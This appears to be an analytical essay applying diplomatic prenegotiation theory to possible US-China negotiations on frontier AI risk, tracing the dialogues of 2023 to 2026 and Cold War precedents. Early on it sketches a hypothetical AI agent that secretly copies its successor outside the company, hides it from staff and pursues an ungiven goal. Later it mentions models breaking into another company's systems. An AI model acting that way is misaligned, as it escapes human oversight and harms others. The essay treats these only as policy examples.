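# What would have to be true before the United States and China could negotiate a binding agreement on frontier AI risk

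## What prenegotiation is, and what a binding AI agreement would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those that developers expect to follow them. A single frontier model can write software, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the leading models. Frontier AI risk is the danger of very large harm from these models. Because harm on that scale would cross borders, some researchers and officials want the two governments to limit the risk through an agreement that binds both. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, and others think one would be unwise or out of reach.

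Before states bargain over an issue like frontier AI risk, they usually have to work out whether to negotiate, with whom, and about what. Scholars of diplomacy call this period prenegotiation. It begins when a party first considers negotiating and ends when the parties start formal bargaining or give up the idea. Much of what scholars know about it comes from conflicts in the Middle East and other territorial disputes, with a few cases from trade and arms control, so applying it to AI requires some care.

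### What the two governments would be bargaining over

One risk is misuse by groups that answer to no state. Before the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, it had sprayed anthrax over part of the city. The anthrax caused no known deaths because the sect had grown a harmless vaccine strain. A capable AI model might have helped the sect find the mistake.

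Loss of human control is harder to illustrate from history. Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a model that acts on computers over many steps) to help train the agent's successor. The agent copies the successor to machines outside the company, hides the copy from the staff, and keeps working towards a goal that nobody gave it. No one intended harm, and the government of the country where it happened might not hear of it for weeks.

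Military escalation has a closer precedent. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and told his superiors. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. If AI systems take over part of this work, commanders could have less time to question a false warning, and the other side's systems could then react to their response.

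Each government would have to ask different things of the other depending on the risk. To guard against misuse by a sect or a criminal gang, each could police its own companies and pass on warnings. To guard against loss of control over an AI system, each would need to care about what happens inside the other's laboratories. Escalation begins in the two states' armed forces, and both governments are secretive about these.

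### What makes an agreement binding

An agreement is binding under international law when the states making it intend to create legal obligations. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it treats much of the convention as customary law.

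Courts decide whether a document is binding by looking at its text and circumstances, not its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain were bound by minutes their foreign ministers had signed at a meeting, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude a treaty. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal held that the 2002 declaration in which China and its Southeast Asian neighbours promised restraint in the South China Sea was a political document and not a binding agreement. Because wording matters, negotiators argue over single verbs. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, the American delegation insisted on "should" instead of "shall" in the clause on developed countries' emission targets, because a legal duty might have required the Senate's consent.

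A treaty in force obliges each party to perform it in good faith. A serious breach is a legal wrong, and the other side may respond by suspending its own performance. No police force enforces these obligations, and most arms treaties allow parties to withdraw. The United States, for example, gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. A binding AI agreement is therefore one that a government can't break or leave without more serious legal and reputational consequences than it would face for going back on a non-binding statement.

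### From an exchange of views to a treaty

Governments can do a good deal short of a binding agreement. They can exchange views without committing to anything. They can also issue a joint statement, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did at Geneva in 1985 when they declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. That statement did not require either country to scrap any missiles.

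A confidence-building measure goes further because it asks states to act, though usually by giving notice or being more open rather than by limiting their weapons. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states promised to give three weeks' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The Final Act was expressly not a treaty. A second document, agreed at Stockholm in 1986, lowered the threshold and added inspections, but it too was only politically binding. Legal limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft came fifteen years after Helsinki, in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

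States do not always adopt confidence-building measures before they make binding agreements. The hotline agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1963 was both a confidence-building measure and legally binding.

In a dialogue, officials exchange views and information, and neither side makes its conduct depend on the other's. It becomes a negotiation when each side offers to limit or change what it does in return for something. Jeong's *International Negotiation* defines negotiation similarly, as parties who prefer different outcomes trading concessions to get what they want and looking for an outcome all can accept. Bendahmane and McDonald's *International Negotiation* (1984), the record of a US State Department conference, includes a much wider definition by the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher. He counts any communication meant to influence another government's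 decision, even building a missile. By that definition, Washington and Beijing have been negotiating about AI for years through export rules and speeches. The narrower definition is better for telling whether bargaining has begun. The two governments used the word "dialogue" for the talks they announced in September 2026, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (SI Dialogue). SI is the Trump administration's term for AI.

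### Saunders's three phases

Harold Saunders, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the Near East when Egypt and Israel met at Camp David in 1978, wrote an early and influential outline of prenegotiation. His *Pre-Negotiation Phase* (Saunders, 1984) divides the peaceful settlement of a conflict into four stages, the last of which is the negotiation itself. He complained that scholars started too late, with the decision to explore negotiating, and had little to offer diplomats who were trying to produce that decision.

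The first phase of prenegotiation is defining the problem. How a country defines the problem limits what it will do about it, and reaching that definition is a political process, often involving a long national dispute. Saunders conceded that all this could be classed as domestic decision-making, but thought that a policymaker who wants a negotiation cannot separate the two.

The next stage is the commitment to negotiate. Each side's leaders have to conclude that the present situation no longer serves their interests. They also have to see the outline of a settlement they could live with and some chance of getting past suspicion of the adversary, and believe that the balance of forces allows a fair result. Hopes about the future can keep leaders from reaching the first conclusion. Neither the Israelis nor the Palestinians felt they had to negotiate. Palestinians living under occupation had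 every reason to dislike the present, Saunders observed, but many believed that Arab numbers would win in the end. Some Israelis were content to hold the territory without taking full political responsibility for the people in it.

Hafez al-Assad of Syria said openly that the Arabs could not negotiate until they matched Israel's military strength. Anwar Sadat of Egypt did not expect that to happen, and after almost a year of weighing other options he went to war in 1973. In Saunders's reading, he did so less to win back land than to draw in the superpowers and overcome the humiliation of the 1967 defeat.

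Arranging the negotiation is the last phase before talks begin. The parties settle objectives and procedures, and they argue over code words and sometimes over the shape of the table. This can take months or years.

Telling the phases apart matters because a government that misjudges which phase it is in will use the wrong tool. Saunders recalled the shuttle diplomacy of 1974, when Henry Kissinger flew between Israel and Syria for 35 days. More than a week in, Kissinger told astonished reporters that he was still discussing principles and had no text. (His team had its own draft but kept it out of the talks.) He feared that once drafting began, arguments about wording would obscure disagreements over substance. By the same reasoning, even a well-made model treaty on AI does little for two governments that do not yet agree on what it is supposed to prevent.

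### A conflict in which the parties disagreed about the problem

Saunders based his account on the Arab-Israeli conflict, where he thought the basic problem was that people did not agree on what the problem was.

In the 1940s the conflict was easy to define because two peoples, Jewish immigrants and Palestinian Arabs, claimed the same land. After 1949 Israel was a state, the Palestinians were refugees or second-class citizens, and the Arab governments took the Palestinians' place in the conflict. For about twenty years diplomats therefore described it as a conflict between states. In the late 1960s the Palestinians began to insist again that they were a people, represented by the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and in 1974 the Arab governments recognised the PLO as their sole legitimate representative. A year later the US government said that the Palestinian question was in many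 ways the heart of the conflict. At Camp David in 1978, Egypt, Israel and the United States accepted that the states could not make peace without dealing with it. But when Saunders spoke in 1983, the Israeli government again saw the conflict as a dispute between states and regarded the Palestinians as Arabs whom existing countries could absorb.

Each definition implied a different negotiation. If the conflict was between states, Israel should negotiate borders with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. If it was between two peoples, Israel would have to negotiate a Palestinian political future with the PLO, which it refused to meet. Much of the apparent obstruction was a fight over which definition to use. Saunders saw the terrorist attacks of the 1970s, the contest over the PLO's observer status at the United Nations and Israel's war in Lebanon in 1982 partly as episodes in that fight. He also recalled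 a PLO leader's remark that President Reagan's peace plan of September 1982 needed only one more word, "self-determination", to change everything. Saunders took this as a demand that the other side acknowledge who the Palestinians were, rather than as a bargaining point.

Saunders concluded that negotiation will fail unless the parties share some common definition of the problem. William Ury, a negotiation specialist at Harvard, objected in a remark that Bendahmane and McDonald print beside the chapter. He argued that Egypt and Israel made peace because they defined the problem differently. Egypt cared about sovereignty over the Sinai and Israel cared about security, so each could get what it wanted most. If both had cared about sovereignty, there might have been no treaty.

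A trade case supports the same point. Elyse Wakelin's 2010 essay for E-International Relations describes how Canada and the United States approached free trade in the 1980s. Canada wanted secure access to the American market, while the United States was concerned about unfair practices by its trading partners. They still negotiated. Saunders himself sometimes required only that the parties define the problem similarly enough to address the same issues. This weaker requirement withstands Ury's objection and is more useful for AI. Beijing and Washington could meet it while fearing different things, provided that one set of promises would address both fears.

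### When the period begins and ends

Scholars define prenegotiation differently, and whether the United States and China are in it depends on the definition. *Negotiating in the Balkans* (Pantev, 2000) collects the main ones. According to the political scientist I. William Zartman, prenegotiation begins when a party considers negotiation as an option and tells the other side so. It ends when the parties agree to formal negotiations or one of them drops the idea. In between, they move from pursuing competing one-sided solutions towards looking for a solution together.

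Raymond Cohen, who studied how culture affects diplomacy, limited prenegotiation to a much shorter period, counting only the contacts that prepare for a negotiation the parties have already agreed to hold. Otherwise, he argued, the whole history of a relationship would count as prenegotiation and the term would explain nothing. His concern is reasonable, but his definition leaves out how states come to agree to negotiate. Two governments that had talked about AI for a decade without agreeing to bargain would not yet have begun prenegotiation by Cohen's definition. If anything, Saunders's definition is too broad, and he admitted that critics might think he had stretched the theory of negotiation too far.

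Parties can also fall back to an earlier stage. Saunders wrote that after the Egyptian-Israeli treaty, diplomats who turned to the Palestinian question had to start again with people who would not recognise each other. In *When Formal Negotiations Fail*, Ramsbotham and Schiff similarly argue that mediators should return to preparing the ground for negotiation after a collapse like that of the Israeli-Palestinian talks mediated by US Secretary of State John Kerry.

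### What the period is for

Unlike Saunders, who focused on the order of events, Zartman focused on what the parties accomplish in prenegotiation. According to Pantev, the first function Zartman lists is reducing risk. A leader who offers to negotiate may look weak or walk into a trap, and early contacts reduce that uncertainty. They also let each side estimate what it would lose through concessions, agreement or failure before it commits to anything.

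The parties also need to expect reciprocity, which Zartman calls requitement. Each must become convinced that the other will answer a concession with one of its own, since a side that is sure it will get nothing back has no reason to concede anything. This is hard between AI rivals because a laboratory that slows down gives up something at once and gets only a promise in return.

A public that has heard for years that the other country is an enemy will not welcome a deal with it, so leaders also have to build a coalition at home that prefers a settlement to victory. Zartman added that the side that first wants to talk should help build such a coalition inside the other country. The parties also narrow the possible agreements to a few that look promising, and they may suspend some hostile acts to test whether they can trust each other. Finally, they choose who will take part in the negotiations.

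The choice of participants can determine whether a negotiation takes place. Wakelin, in E-International Relations, contrasts the Canadian case, where the participants were obvious, with the Middle East in 1977. The first plan for talks there involved eight parties, including the Soviet Union, Syria and the PLO. Israel would not sit down with the PLO, and by the end of September the organisers had to leave it out. A second attempt limited the talks to Egypt and Israel, with the United States as the third party, and led to Camp David.

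### Stein's rival view

Zartman treated prenegotiation as the opening stage of negotiation. Janice Gross Stein, a Canadian political scientist who edited a 1989 volume of case studies on the subject, saw it as a separate process that structures the later talks. Pantev reports that she concluded from five cases that prenegotiation always framed the problem and set the limits of what followed. In at least half of the cases, it also fixed the agenda. Even where it produced only a rough agenda, it established what the talks would exclude, which made them less uncertain and less complex.

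Arms control offers some support. Fred Iklé, a former director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the State Department conference that choices made under President Johnson had shaped the categories and results of both rounds of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (in Bendahmane and McDonald). Johnson left office in January 1969, ten months before the first round opened. Negotiators finished the text of the 1963 nuclear test ban in ten days, which Fisher cited at the same conference as proof that states can move fast, but American, British and Soviet diplomats had been arguing about a test ban since 1958.

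Stein also questioned Saunders's sequence. In her cases the parties did define the problem early, though without a shared diagnosis, which supports Ury's view. But the commitment to negotiate came at no fixed point in the sequence. Leaders who thought negotiation very risky wanted to reduce uncertainty first. According to a passage by Stein quoted in E-International Relations, neither Egypt nor Israel would commit itself until it knew who would take part, what the boundaries were and what was on the agenda. Saunders places those matters in the phase after commitment. The fact that Washington and Beijing are discussing formats and agendas therefore does not show that either has decided to bargain, though the discussions may still be useful without that decision.

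The dispute between Zartman and Stein affects how one judges a failure, although Pantev found no proof that it mattered outside universities. If prenegotiation is only the first stage of negotiation, contacts that lead to no talks have achieved nothing.

Stein held that prenegotiation can achieve something even when no negotiation follows, because each side learns about the other and about itself. American and Chinese officials who never bargained over a treaty might still find out what the other government regards as a dangerous AI incident, and whom to call about one. Saunders saw a related benefit in the 1970s. In a remark that Bendahmane and McDonald record, he said that he and his colleagues did not expect to solve the Palestinian question, but that pursuing a settlement kept the conflict within bounds and brought the United States closer to Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Israel at the same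 time.

But Stein warned, in passages that E-International Relations quotes, that after a failed prenegotiation each side may learn the worst about the other and find force more attractive.

A prenegotiation can lead to talks and still have been done badly. Israel and the PLO met secretly in Norway over eight months of 1993 and agreed to mutual recognition and a Declaration of Principles. Gewurz, in *Transition from Conflict*, credits the first months, from January to March, with letting each side judge the other's needs and intentions. Schiff (2012) agrees that the channel brought the leaders to official negotiations, but argues that the leaders left the functions of prenegotiation unfinished and that the Oslo process later collapsed as a result. A government in a hurry to announce AI talks runs the same risk.

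### The conditions

All this rests on a small number of cases, and in most of the famous ones the parties did begin negotiating. Pantev wrote in 2000 that nobody had yet formulated a thorough theory of prenegotiation. The conditions drawn from the literature have therefore usually helped, but nobody has shown that all of them are necessary. Seven apply to a binding agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI risk.

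1. The two governments define the problem in ways that a single negotiation could address, even if they do not fear the same thing.
2. Each finds that going on without an agreement hurts, and believes that the other would accept terms it could live with. Zartman called such a moment ripe. Discontent alone is not enough: Stein, in *The Turning Point*, traces both the Arab-Israeli wars up to 1973 and the diplomacy afterwards to dissatisfaction with the status quo. Outside pressure has sometimes made up for missing hope, as Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, acknowledges, but it is hard to name a third party that could push these two states into a room.
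3. Some event, or the fear of one, gets leaders to consider negotiating. Stein counted the wish to avoid a crisis among the usual triggers.
4. Neither side thinks itself too weak to get a fair bargain or so strong that it needs none, and neither makes AI talks wait on concessions over chips, trade or Taiwan that the other will not give.
5. Each expects the other to repay its concessions, which in the case of AI means that it must have some way of checking.
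6. People whom both leaderships trust can explore terms before anyone is committed, whether in secret official contacts or in Track 2 talks, which bring together private experts only.
7. Those who take part can speak for their governments, and there is enough support at home for each government to keep what it promises.

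## What the two governments have agreed so far

Since November 2023, the leaders of the United States and China have agreed three times to hold talks on AI, and officials have publicly confirmed two sessions. The two governments have also announced one shared position on nuclear weapons and promised to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. None of this is binding in the sense of the Vienna Convention.

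### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023 to 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. Fudan University traces the official AI talks to that meeting, where the two presidents agreed to start them. Each government announced the agreement in its own account of the summit, but neither gave a date or an agenda for the talks. Officials first met six months later.

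That meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call it a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the White House said it had raised Chinese misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, whereas Fudan University describes a discussion of AI risks and global governance.

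When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments announced that the presidents had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, attributes this to the Geneva meeting. That is possible, but the Geneva meeting was six months earlier and had not gone well.

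The Lima statement is still the most specific thing on AI that both governments have put in writing. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each side already wanted. The statement did not define human control or provide a way to check it. It also did not cover AI systems that supply information to the people making the decision. If an AI system had given Stanislav Petrov his false report of incoming missiles in 1983, the Soviet Union would still have met the Lima standard, because a human would have decided whether to fire.

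### The Beijing summit of May 2026

According to aisafetychina, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the revival of these talks to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He ranked the planned AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements. China confirmed the talks four days later, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question at a daily briefing. He said that the presidents had had constructive exchanges and had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue,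 according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of developing AI and governing it better for the good of humanity, and did not mention non-state actors.

By May the two governments had agreed to talk, but only one had said what the talks would cover. Bessent expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. In July there were rumours that Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, would lead the Chinese side. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that choosing such a senior politician would repeat the mismatch in Geneva unless both sides also brought experts.

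### New York and Washington, September 2026

Trade officials ended up handling the talks. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported on 21 September that the two teams had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Three days later, the commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI and placed it under the trade consultation mechanism (Qin, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). By calling it the first, the ministry treated the dialogue as new rather than as a second round of the Geneva talks.

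*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent, representing the United States in New York, proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump meanwhile said publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

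Late on the last night of the summit, the White House published a list of results, *Fact Sheet* (2026), which included two promises on AI. Earlier that day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The Chinese government published its own version of the results on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the relevant sentences from both.

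| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
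| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese sentences are so alike that officials must have settled most of the wording together. The most visible difference is the American use of "superintelligence" for AI. The word ordinarily means AI far more capable than any human, but the administration uses it for all AI, so it does not narrow the subject. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI" throughout.

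In both versions, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views. Neither government committed to limiting or testing a model, or to sharing anything specific. A court would probably not find a legal obligation here, even under the generous approach the International Court of Justice took to the Qatar-Bahrain minutes. The September promises appeared in two separate announcements, not one signed text, and they committed the governments only to meet and to set something up.

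The same summit produced more substantive results in other areas. On trade, the governments were working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods in each direction. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Chinese foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications. The tariff talks are a negotiation in the strict sense, since each side lowers its duties in return for the other doing the same. Bessent and He Lifeng therefore already bargain with each other over trade, but so far they have either chosen not to bargain over AI or not had permission to.

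### The incident channel

The incident channel comes closer to an exchange of obligations than anything else the two governments have agreed on AI. Washington would warn Beijing about a dangerous failure in an American laboratory because it expected Beijing to do the same. A warning could embarrass the government that gave it and reveal something about its most advanced models, so neither would want to be the only one reporting.

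The September texts do not explain how the channel would work. Berkowitz immediately noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's proposal in New York covered incidents affecting national security, but neither government's published sentence includes that qualification. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after receiving a warning.

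These gaps matter because most AI incidents would not be obvious emergencies. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim was not Chinese and no government had ordered the attack. Washington would probably have had to report it if a loss of control counts wherever it happens, but perhaps not if only incidents that threaten the other country count. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

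American and Soviet diplomats had to settle similar details. The 1963 hotline memorandum specified the equipment and the cable route, which ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A 1971 agreement listed events that required a warning, including an unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The AI channel has no such list, and no one has announced a terminal for it.

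At least some people in Beijing want to fill these gaps with rules. In October the state broadcaster's social media account Yuyuan Tantian published *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. After speaking to people involved on the Chinese side, it reported that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to move on to specific issues in November. It suggested that the two sides first agree on a common classification of risks, including which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The account also wanted other countries to have a voice.

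This was not an official agenda, and the account comes from a source with an interest in making China look like the more willing partner. But a reporting duty with a deadline and a penalty would be much more than an exchange of views.

### Shenzhen, and the November session

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the talks should also prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". In May he had spoken mainly of keeping models away from non-state actors, so the American view of the dialogue's purpose had broadened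 in six months. EconoTimes found no corresponding list of goals in the Chinese government's public summary.

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent presented the dialogue together with the new trade and investment bodies. Two days later, the state newspaper China Daily replied in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). It welcomed talks on AI risk but accused Washington of contradicting itself by restricting high-technology exports to China.

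Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of this understanding is uncertain because his wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first mentioned "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. A drone could not choose its own target under the first wording, but the last would allow a commander to order an attack and leave every later choice to machines.

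The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reproduces Xinhua's report of the meeting. According to the report, Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The report doesn't mention military decisions. The two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not one specifically for AI.

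China's silence does not prove that Bessent made the understanding up. Xi may have agreed to something in conversation that his officials preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have taken a general remark about human control as a specific promise. Either way, the understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons but is weaker than the 2024 Lima statement, when both governments published the same commitment. Since Shenzhen, only the United States has described the understanding, in a television interview and in wording that changed from one sentence to the next.

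It is unclear whether the November session of the SI Dialogue took place. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that neither government had announced a separate date for it. A week later, after the presidents had met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the session as due that month. He proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have announced a session since. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count it as the promised session, or officials may have met privately without publishing a result.

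Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their unfinished business is mainly trade. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, they are expected to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which they extended by two months in September. Neither government has announced an AI agreement or a session of the dialogue for Miami. At a minimum, one could hope the meeting produces a date for the next session and a named office at each end of the incident channel.

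### Should the dialogue become a negotiation?

MacCarthy and Schonander want government specialists from both countries to meet regularly and compare how they assess and reduce a few technical risks, including cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The specialists would compare testing methods and ways of keeping models within safe environments. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other, and MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments should not aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms".

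MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, if testing models for help with bioweapons is sensible, each country should do it whatever the other does. A government that will act only in return for a concession may delay something it ought to do anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander also think the two sides trust each other too little to bargain. They fear that a negotiation would draw in chip controls and China's preference for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and that Beijing would suspect Washington of using safety to hold back China's industry. Limits on releasing models might come up later, once specialists had built some trust.

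This is a sensible way to begin, and close to what the governments announced in September, but it has two weaknesses. Trade and politics took over the Geneva talks even though those were not a negotiation either, so refusing to bargain does not by itself keep other disputes out. Parallel action also only works where each country would want the precaution even if the other did nothing. If both governments came to believe that a certain kind of training run was dangerous, but that whoever stopped first would fall behind, sharing best practices would not help them, because each would need to know that the other would stop too.

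Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to reach that kind of commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as favouring safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He thinks the safety talks should not cover these controls, because competition over chips need not prevent cooperation on safety.

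The case for constraints is that some of the danger to each country comes from models built in the other. However strictly Washington regulates American laboratories, a Chinese model could still escape control, and Beijing faces the same risk from American models. But under McGuire's version, Beijing would be accepting limits on its AI from a government that is trying to hold that AI back by other means. Chinese officials would have to believe that the limits were about safety, and the China Daily editorial suggests that this would be hard.

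Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, takes a position between these two. He does not expect arms control, but in the passages that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he thinks the dialogue could produce a "crisis management mechanism", with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by non-state actors. A government can accept such a mechanism without limiting what its companies build. The two governments would still need to agree on what counts as a crisis, and Triolo argues that senior politicians cannot do this without people who know cyber operations, intelligence and AI laboratories.

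MacCarthy and Schonander replied in July that even this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to create an incident channel, which is part of what Triolo had in mind. This is consistent with MacCarthy and Schonander's view, since they had allowed for urgent contact outside scheduled meetings and the governments have not agreed on any red lines. But officials will have to decide what to send through the channel, which will be difficult without the definitions Triolo asked for. Agreeing on reporting duties would be a negotiation, even if the governments call the talks something else.

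Chinese specialists differ in similar ways. In views aisafetychina collected around the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow steps, such as technical exchanges and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the governments to go further and build on the Lima statement with more detailed controls and red lines that both could accept.

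Apart from any agreement they might produce, safety talks would also show Washington how far Chinese AI has advanced and where it is vulnerable, according to former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This may help win over sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. They could hope to learn the same things about American models.

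### Where the record stands on Saunders's phases

According to Saunders, the two governments are still in the first phase, defining the problem. The topics that Yuyuan Tantian proposed for November, such as what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, belong to that phase. Since May, American officials have named non-state actors, untested models, misunderstandings and military decisions as reasons to talk. The Chinese side has mostly kept to the general idea of human control.

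Neither government has publicly committed to negotiating limits on frontier AI. In September, Trump wanted to leave the matter where it was, whereas Saunders expected discontent with the status quo to come before negotiations. Xi has spoken more warmly of cooperation but has not publicly offered to restrict Chinese models in return for American restrictions.

The governments have nevertheless begun some of the work of Saunders's third phase, arranging the talks, by picking lead officials, a format and a month. This is out of order in Saunders's account, though not in Stein's. So far they have arranged only a dialogue, which could lead to a negotiation or to years of meetings without one.

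None of this is prenegotiation yet by Cohen's definition. By Zartman's, prenegotiation begins once either government tells the other that it is considering a negotiation. There is no public evidence that either has done so on limits for frontier models, though they may have in private. Prenegotiation has begun in Zartman's sense only on the incident channel, which Washington proposed and Beijing accepted in principle. The two governments still have to agree on what each will report.

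## Agreeing on what the problem is

Two governments can describe a danger in the same words, and both want to avoid it, and still have nothing to negotiate. Suppose two countries fish the same sea, their catches are falling, and both say they want to protect the stock. If one government thinks there are too many boats and the other blames warmer water, a limit on boats makes sense only to the first. They would share a problem if they agreed closely enough about the cause for promises by each to help both. Until then, neither knows what to ask of the other, which is why Saunders made agreeing on the problem the first phase.

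The United States and China have tried relying on agreed wording alone. During Xi's state visit in 2015, they promised not to steal trade secrets through computer networks with the intent of giving their companies an advantage. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the coming AI talks for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

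### How missile defences and offensive missiles became one problem

In 1967 Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether missile defences made one more likely. American arms-control theorists thought anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to shoot down incoming warheads, could be harmful because each superpower deterred attack by being able to strike back after suffering one. If the Soviet Union built a good defence, American planners would worry that their surviving missiles could not get through, and would build more missiles or fit several warheads to each. Soviet planners would see the larger force and expand the defence. Both countries would spend more without becoming safer. By this reasoning, limits on either missiles or missile defences would not last without limits on the other.

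The Soviet Union paraded an anti-ballistic missile system in November 1964. Maurer (2018) explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that President Johnson did not want to answer with an American system while paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, but feared that conservatives would punish him for holding back alone. On 4 January 1967 he discussed the matter with his military chiefs and science advisers to three presidents, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). The scientists argued against a missile defence. On 21 January Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposing talks to "curb the strategic arms race". Kosygin replied five weeks later that he was "prepared to continue the exchange of views", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the two letters.

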